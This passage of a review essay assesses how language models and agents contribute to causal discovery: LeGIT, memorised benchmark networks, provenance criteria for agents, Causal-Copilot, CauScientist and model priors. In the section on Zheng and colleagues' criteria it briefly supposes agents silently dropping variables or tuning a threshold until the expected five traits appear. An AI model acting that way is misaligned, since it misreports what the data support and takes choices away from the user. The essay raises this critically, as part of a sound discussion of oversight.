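| Insurance (car insurance) | 27 | 16.4 ± 3.1 | 14.2 ± 3.4 | 12.6 ± 0.8 |
| Child (disease in newborns) | 20 | 2.8 ± 0.8 | 2.0 ± 0.6 | 2.2 ± 1.0 |
| Asia (lung disease) | 8 | 1.0 ± 0.0 | 1.4 ± 0.5 | 0.8 ± 0.8 |

LeGIT had a lower average than GIT on every network, but the spreads overlap. The difference is more than twice its standard error (a measure of how much it would vary by chance) only on Insurance.

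The evidence is better when data are scarce. With 16 samples per round instead of 32, LeGIT reduced the SHD from 27.2 to 21.0 on Alarm and from 22.4 to 18.2 on Insurance. We would expect this if GPT-4o helps most when the numerical estimates are poor. Li and colleagues did not test humans in this setting.

The claim in the paper's abstract that LeGIT "even surpasses humans" is too strong. The humans did slightly better on Child, by SHD and both of the paper's other measures, and none of LeGIT's leads over them reaches twice its standard error. The humans were also five educated people rather than specialists such as anaesthetists or insurance analysts, so the test is weak evidence of how LeGIT compares with experts in each subject. It does suggest that GPT-4o can choose about as well as educated people, and more cheaply.

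It is less clear that LeGIT works because GPT-4o finds influential variables. One baseline chose targets at random, with probability proportional to each variable's true number of outgoing arrows. It had an SHD of 29.4 on Alarm and 25.8 on Insurance, worse than cycling through all the variables (25.0 and 17.4). Favoring influential variables for all 33 rounds is evidently a poor strategy, perhaps because it neglects the others, but favoring them could still be a good way to start. Li and colleagues don't report a test of this, such as giving GIT the same kind of start with targets chosen without a language model.

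A proof also shows that LeGIT eventually finds the true graph. It assumes that there are no hidden confounders and that GIT would find the graph with enough data, so it doesn't show that GPT-4o speeds up the search.

A more practical limitation is that LeGIT assumes researchers can intervene on every variable, but they can't randomly assign people a socioeconomic status. For Alarm, GPT-4o's suggestions included a severe allergic reaction and a dangerous loss of fluid, which no hospital would induce for an experiment. A usable version would have to choose only from interventions that are possible and ethical, which may exclude the most informative ones.

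### Knowledge of the subject and skill at experiments

GPT-4o contributes more to LeGIT through its knowledge of lungs and cars than through skill at designing experiments. That knowledge is useless when variables have meaningless names, and several capable models have chosen experiments badly in that setting. In the benchmark by Deb and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6's F1 score for arrows fell from 36% when it could only observe to 32% when it could also intervene. The PC algorithm's score rose from 14% to 43% with the simple rule of intervening on the variable with the most undecided lines.

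In *Causal Discovery Bench*, even when Liu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the true graph and asked it only to estimate the effects, it did not run a controlled experiment in any of 15 trials. GPT-6 Astra runs such experiments without being told to, so newer models may be able to take over more of the later rounds. Given the models available at the time of LeGIT, it made sense to have GPT-4o make the first choices and a numerical method make the rest.

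### Had GPT-4o seen the answers?

LeGIT's advantage may depend on GPT-4o's familiarity with the test networks. All four are decades old and appear in a widely used public repository, so they were probably in GPT-4o's training data. Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025) tested how well models such as GPT-4 had memorized these networks in *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*. They gave the model a network's name and a list of its variables, and asked it to supply the arrows. Its F1 score was 1.00 for Asia, 0.49 for Alarm, 0.44 for Child and 0.36 for Insurance.

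Two other papers found a similar difference between Asia and the larger networks. In *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026), GPT-5-nano recited Asia almost perfectly but returned an empty list for Alarm. In *Bayesian Network Structure Discovery Using Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o drew the whole graph from descriptions of the variables, without data. It reproduced Asia exactly, but its SHD was 32.0 on Alarm, 46.2 on Insurance and 22.0 on Child. LeGIT's graphs were much more accurate on these three, so most of their arrows must have come from the data.

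The Asia result is therefore no evidence that LeGIT would work on an unfamiliar system. For the other networks, GPT-4o probably could not reproduce the whole graph from memory, but it only had to suggest a few good starting points, and partial memory might be enough for that.

One of GPT-4o's sample answers suggests that it was not simply reciting the Child network. In the true graph, the newborn's disease directly causes seven other variables, which makes it an obvious target. GPT-4o left it out and instead named three of its effects, along with a lack of oxygen at birth. This may be because the prompt described the disease as methemoglobinemia, a blood disorder, although the network models congenital heart disease. A model recalling the graph would probably have chosen the disease anyway.

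Srivastava and colleagues also reduce the problem by testing on causal graphs that experts published after a model was trained. On one such graph, about Alzheimer's disease, a language model alone reached an F1 of 0.54, compared with 0.93 on Asia. Using the model's graph as a starting point for PC raised the score to 0.67, better than either method alone. So general knowledge can help with a graph the model has not seen, at least when the task is to interpret existing data. Li and colleagues did not test whether it also helps in choosing experiments on such a graph.

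## How much of a causal analysis should an AI agent carry out?

In the Alzheimer's example, PC produced a better graph when it started from one that a language model had drawn. But *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* (Zheng, Verma and colleagues, 2026) argues against routinely letting models supply arrows. Zhang is the last of its six authors. The paper is about agents, language models that can use tools and carry out several steps of a task on their own.

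The main objection is that nobody can tell afterwards where an arrow in a model's causal graph came from. Suppose a hospital's graph has an arrow from a drug to kidney damage. The arrow may reflect the hospital's patients, a paper in the model's training text, the wording of the prompt, or a mechanism the model made up. An arrow that came from the patients is new evidence about the drug, but one that came from the paper only repeats an existing claim, and anyone who treats the graph as confirmation counts the same evidence twice.

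A more capable model does not by itself solve this problem, which concerns the source of the evidence rather than the model's accuracy. Even if the model were right about 99 arrows out of 100, the hospital still could not say which arrows its own patients' data support.

The same objection applies to priors, which are judgments about how likely an arrow is before anyone looks at the data, and to constraints, such as a ban on a particular arrow. Zheng and colleagues also worry about small steps that an agent might take silently, such as dropping a variable, changing a threshold, or directing an undecided arrow to make the graph easier to read. They propose five criteria:

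- Separation: the agent's suggestions stay outside the algorithm that draws the graph.
- Visibility: the user can see the assumptions, the choice of method and every change to the data.
- Traceability: each part of the graph has a record of the data, settings, diagnostics and decisions behind it.
- Reversibility: the user can inspect and undo any step that an agent supported.
- User approval: background knowledge becomes a constraint only if the user agrees.

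They foresee an exception if developers someday train models on causal principles, with explicit assumptions and known conditions for correct answers. If such models came with formal guarantees, agents could take part in causal discovery itself. A high benchmark score is not such a guarantee. PC already has one, since it finds the correct Markov equivalence class when there is enough data, faithfulness holds and there are no hidden confounders.

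The rule is stricter in one respect than the argument requires. A capable agent can write a script that tests for independence, and anyone can rerun the script to see how the data led to an arrow in the causal graph. The arrow's source is then clear even though an agent found it, provided the record includes the analyses the agent tried and discarded.

### A personality questionnaire, stage by stage

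Zheng and colleagues built their criteria into causal-learn+, an online platform that puts agents around the algorithms in causal-learn. The CMU CLeaR-Aether Group announced the platform in June 2026. Zhang leads the group with three Carnegie Mellon colleagues and Biwei Huang of Aether AI.

The paper's example is a Big Five personality questionnaire. It has 50 statements, such as "I am the life of the party", with ten for each of five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Nearly 20,000 people gave complete answers on a five-point scale. Nobody can measure the traits directly, so the analysis has to infer hidden variables from the answers.

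| Stage | What the agent may do | What it leaves to others |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | Summarize the questions and flag missing answers or statements with reversed wording | The user judges whether the data are ready |
| Preprocessing | Explain how rescaling answers or excluding questions could affect the graph | The user accepts or rejects each change |
| Choice of algorithm | Explain why hidden traits call for a method that allows hidden variables | The user chooses the method |
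| Expert knowledge | Retrieve background on the Big Five and on rival theories of personality | The user or an expert approves any constraint |
| Causal discovery | Start the chosen algorithm and collect its output | The algorithm runs every test and draws the graph |
| Interpretation | Explain the graph's symbols and draft a report | Experts judge what the hidden variables and arrows mean |

For the discovery stage, the example uses Rank-based Latent Causal Discovery (RLCD), which Dong, Huang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *A Versatile Causal Discovery Framework to Allow Causally-Related Hidden Variables*, also with Zhang as last author. RLCD looks for the pattern that a hidden variable leaves in the covariances between answers. Suppose extraversion, with variance 1, influences four answers with strengths 0.8, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.5, and each answer also has independent noise. The covariance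 of two answers is the product of their strengths, so

cov(X₁, X₃) × cov(X₂, X₄) = 0.56 × 0.30 = 0.168

cov(X₁, X₄) × cov(X₂, X₃) = 0.40 × 0.42 = 0.168.

The two results match because a single variable accounts for everything the first two answers share with the last two, which means the table of covariances between the two pairs has rank 1. Two separate hidden variables would usually give rank 2, and RLCD needs more questions to detect them.

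In a real sample the products never match exactly, so someone has to set a threshold for how close they must be. An agent that adjusted this threshold until five hidden variables appeared would reproduce the textbook theory whatever the answers were. Zheng and colleagues warn against such tuning.

RLCD works well in simulations. With 10,000 samples, its F1 score for finding the lines between variables, ignoring direction, ranged from 0.80 to 0.98, depending on the type of graph. None of the five other methods exceeded 0.60. But RLCD assumes that variables are related linearly, which is only roughly true of answers on a five-point scale.

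In the resulting graph, many questions about the same trait share a hidden variable. This is reassuring but not surprising, since the questionnaire's designers wrote ten questions for each trait. The graph also has arrows between hidden variables, which a second algorithm, GIN, helped to direct, and a few arrows between individual answers. One of these runs from the second openness question to the fourth. In the standard questionnaire, the second concerns difficulty understanding abstract ideas and the fourth a lack of interest in them. A language model can explain why difficulty would reduce interest, but it could explain the opposite just as easily. Zheng and colleagues want the agent to present such an arrow as a hypothesis for psychologists to examine, and not to call a hidden variable "conscientiousness" as if the analysis had confirmed it.

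The example illustrates the design but doesn't test it. The graph comes from the 2024 paper, and Zheng and colleagues describe what a careful agent would say without reporting what their own agents said. They write that domain experts validated the graph, but they don't explain how. They report no user study or benchmark of the platform, though they call for both, and the group's news page has listed neither since the launch.

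A user study would be especially informative about the choice of algorithm. The platform offers 20 discovery methods, and CMU recommends it especially to people without specific expertise in causal discovery. They will probably accept whatever the agent suggests, so their approval may be weak evidence that the choice is good.

An agent that recommends a method can cause a false arrow without proposing one itself. In an earlier example, X causes Y, W causes Z, and a hidden variable causes both Y and Z. FCI handles this case correctly, but PC doesn't allow for the hidden variable, so its rules conflict. The independence of X and Z requires an arrow from Z to Y, while the independence of W and Y requires one from Y to Z. Depending on its settings, PC may draw either false arrow. The record would show that the agent recommended PC, but the user would have to think to ask an expert, who could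 then rerun the analysis with FCI.

### Automating the whole pipeline

*Causal-Copilot* (2025), from Biwei Huang's group at the University of California San Diego, takes the opposite approach. Zhang is not an author of the paper, but he and Huang are both co-authors of the causal-learn library (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2024). Given a table or time series, the system selects an algorithm, tunes its settings, runs it, estimates effects, interprets the results and makes recommendations based on them. A language model can also edit arrows that the system rates as only moderately certain.

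Under Zheng and colleagues' criteria, an agent could not tune thresholds or edit arrows. But there is a case for automating these choices, because a doctor or economist who knows little about causal discovery might otherwise use the most familiar algorithm with its default settings. An automatic choice could easily be better.

In its evaluation, *Causal-Copilot* achieved higher F1 scores than existing baselines. All the tests used synthetic data, which work well for checking whether the system picks a good algorithm. They are less useful for judging the edits, because simulated variables usually don't represent anything real that a model could have learned about. The main experiments also don't test the edits separately. Comparing graphs with and without the edits on a real subject whose causes are well established would show whether the edits help.

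### The case for using what a model knows

Data are often scarce and experts expensive, whereas asking a language model costs little. Darvariu, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Large Language Models are Effective Priors for Causal Graph Discovery*, tested whether a model's answers can guide a search algorithm without dictating its result. They asked three small open models whether A causes B, B causes A, or neither, and recorded the probability each model assigned to each option. The algorithm used these probabilities as a soft prior, so it tried some arrows more often but excluded none. It still chose the final graph by a score that measures how well each graph fits the data, with a penalty for complexity.

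The prior worked best when combined with mutual information, which measures how strongly two variables are related in the data. Mutual information is the same in both directions, so the direction has to come from the model. Suppose the mutual information between rain and wet grass is 0.3, and the model gives a probability of 0.7 to rain wetting the grass and 0.1 to the reverse. Multiplying gives 0.21 for the first direction and 0.03 for the second.

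Darvariu and colleagues first built graphs directly from the highest-ranked arrows. On the Insurance network, the average SHD was 92.1 with a random ranking, 79.6 with LLaMA3-8B alone, 68.5 with mutual information alone and 56.0 with both. Even the combined ranking did worse than a graph with no arrows, which would have scored 52 because the true network has 52 arrows. On Child, adding LLaMA3-8B to mutual information raised SHD from 25.7 to 28.0, while adding Mistral-7B lowered it to 23.5.

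The model contributed less in the full search. Guiding the search with both mutual information and LLaMA3-8B reduced the SHD on Insurance by 26% in a short search and 4% in a long one, compared with an unguided search. Mutual information alone reduced it by 23% and 2%.

On Asia, LLaMA2-7B sometimes led to graphs that were closer to the truth but scored worse on the data. Darvariu and colleagues take this as a sign that the model's judgments were accurate although the data did not support them. Such judgments would help someone who wants the most accurate graph but mislead someone who wants to know what the data support. Asia is also the network that GPT-4o could recite, and Darvariu and colleagues acknowledge that their models may have seen the benchmarks in training.

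In *CauScientist*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) let a language model revise a causal graph but check each change against the data. Their system takes one graph from a statistical method and another from a language model, and starts from whichever has the lower Bayesian information criterion (BIC). This score equals −2 log L + k log N, where L is the likelihood of the data given the graph, k the number of parameters and N the sample size. The language model then proposes to add, delete or reverse one arrow at a time, and the system accepts a change only if it lowers the score. The system also keeps a list of rejected changes so that the model doesn't repeat them.

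With this veto, the system accepted only 31% of the proposals from Qwen3-32B, and 40% were invalid for reasons such as creating a cycle. The table shows the average SHD for that model. AVICI is a neural network trained to predict causal graphs from data.

| Network | Qwen3-32B alone | AVICI alone | AVICI with CauScientist | FCI alone | FCI with CauScientist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 0.0 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 16.0 | 1.2 |
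| Asia | 1.4 | 3.4 | 0.4 | 6.0 | 2.2 |
| Alarm | 61.8 | 19.4 | 17.8 | 30.0 | 31.2 |

With AVICI, CauScientist beat both the model and AVICI alone on Asia and Alarm, though the gain over AVICI on Alarm was small. With FCI on Alarm, the graph became slightly less accurate even though every accepted change improved its BIC score, so a better BIC does not guarantee a more accurate graph.

The 53.8% improvement in F1 that the paper's abstract highlights is a rise of 53.8 points on the Cancer network, from 33.3 for FCI to 87.1, but the FCI score cannot be right. The FCI graph had all four true arrows and a precision of 20%, which means that it contained 20 arrows. That is every possible arrow among five variables, so the graph must have included both directions between every pair. FCI never returns such a graph, and the error probably arose when the researchers converted its output. The language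 model alone made no mistakes on the same network.

### Arrows that more data cannot check

A veto is only useful if the score can distinguish between the alternatives. For example, suppose lateness (L) and missing the meeting (M) are each recorded as yes or no, with no experiments. The graph L → M factors the joint distribution P(L, M) as P(L) × P(M | L), and M → L factors it as P(M) × P(L | M). The two products are equal and both graphs need three parameters, so they have the same BIC score.

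If the model proposes L → M first, the score improves because the two variables are related, and the system accepts the arrow. It would have accepted M → L just as readily. It would reject a later proposal to reverse the arrow, because the reversal wouldn't improve the score further. The data therefore show that L and M are connected, but the direction of the arrow comes from the model's first proposal. Peng and colleagues largely avoided this problem by including data from interventions on every variable, but many researchers have only observational data.

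Treating the model's answer as a prior probability doesn't help either. A prior normally matters less as data accumulate, but not when comparing two graphs in the same Markov equivalence class, such as L → M and M → L. By Bayes' theorem, the odds after seeing the data are the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the two likelihoods, which is 1 for these graphs. If the prior odds from the model are nine to one for L → M, they are still nine to one after a million observations.

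Xingyu Wu, Jibin Wu and colleagues argue in *LLM Cannot Discover Causality* (2025) that a language model should not influence whether an arrow exists or which way it points, even through a prior. In experiments on 14 small datasets, they added GPT-4's answers to the score as soft constraints. When the prompts drew on general sources such as Wikipedia, most of the model's errors remained in the final graph. Carefully edited prompts reduced the errors, but that improvement was due to the people who edited them. The researchers suspect that similar prompts, some of which state the known answer, explain many of the favorable results in the literature.

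They also object that adding a prior to a score like BIC combines quantities on different scales. This seems too strong in general. Bayes' theorem justifies adding the logarithm of a prior probability to the log-likelihood, and it is normal for the data to outweigh the prior in large samples. The objection does apply when researchers use an arbitrary rule to turn a model's answers into numbers, since those numbers may not be probabilities.

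Xingyu Wu and colleagues allow a model to guide the search for a graph, as long as a statistical score or test makes the final decision. But guiding the search can amount to deciding the result. Their own method lets the model remove pairs of variables that it rates as very unlikely to be causally related. The algorithm never examines those pairs, so the model has effectively ruled out an arrow between them. And when two graphs have the same score, as with lateness and the meeting, the search may return whichever one the model led it to first. Zheng and colleagues are more consistent because they keep agents out of the search as well.

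### Is an expert's opinion any different?

Zheng and colleagues let a user or domain expert impose constraints, and the user may adopt one that an agent suggested. A model's knowledge can therefore still affect the graph, but as an assumption that a person takes responsibility for. But experts also learn much of what they know by reading, sometimes from papers based on the same data. It isn't obvious why a model's prior, if the record clearly labels it, should be less acceptable than an expert's.

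One reason is that an expert can usually explain which studies or experiences a belief rests on. A model can cite a study too, but the study may have had nothing to do with its answer. Models can also be inconsistent. Darvariu and colleagues found that the probabilities often changed when the prompt named the same two variables in the opposite order, so they averaged both versions. But inconsistency is easy to measure in a model. The researchers phrased each question with 20 different verbs, and few experts would be willing to answer that many versions.

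These differences in reliability and accountability could shrink as models improve, and they don't make a model's prior different in kind. Neither opinion is evidence from the data at hand, and an agent can mark both as assumptions in the graph. The argument about sources therefore supports a strict labelling rule better than it supports a ban on model priors.

The labels would also have to cover any arrows that follow from the original assumption. Suppose there are no hidden confounders, and the data leave two undirected lines, one between the stalled car and lateness and one between lateness and the missed meeting. If a model or an expert directs the first line from the car to lateness, the second must run from lateness to the missed meeting, because the data rule out two arrows pointing into lateness. The algorithm adds the second arrow, but only because of the first. Running the algorithm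 with and without the assumption would reveal both, and readers who distrust the assumption could disregard every arrow that changed.
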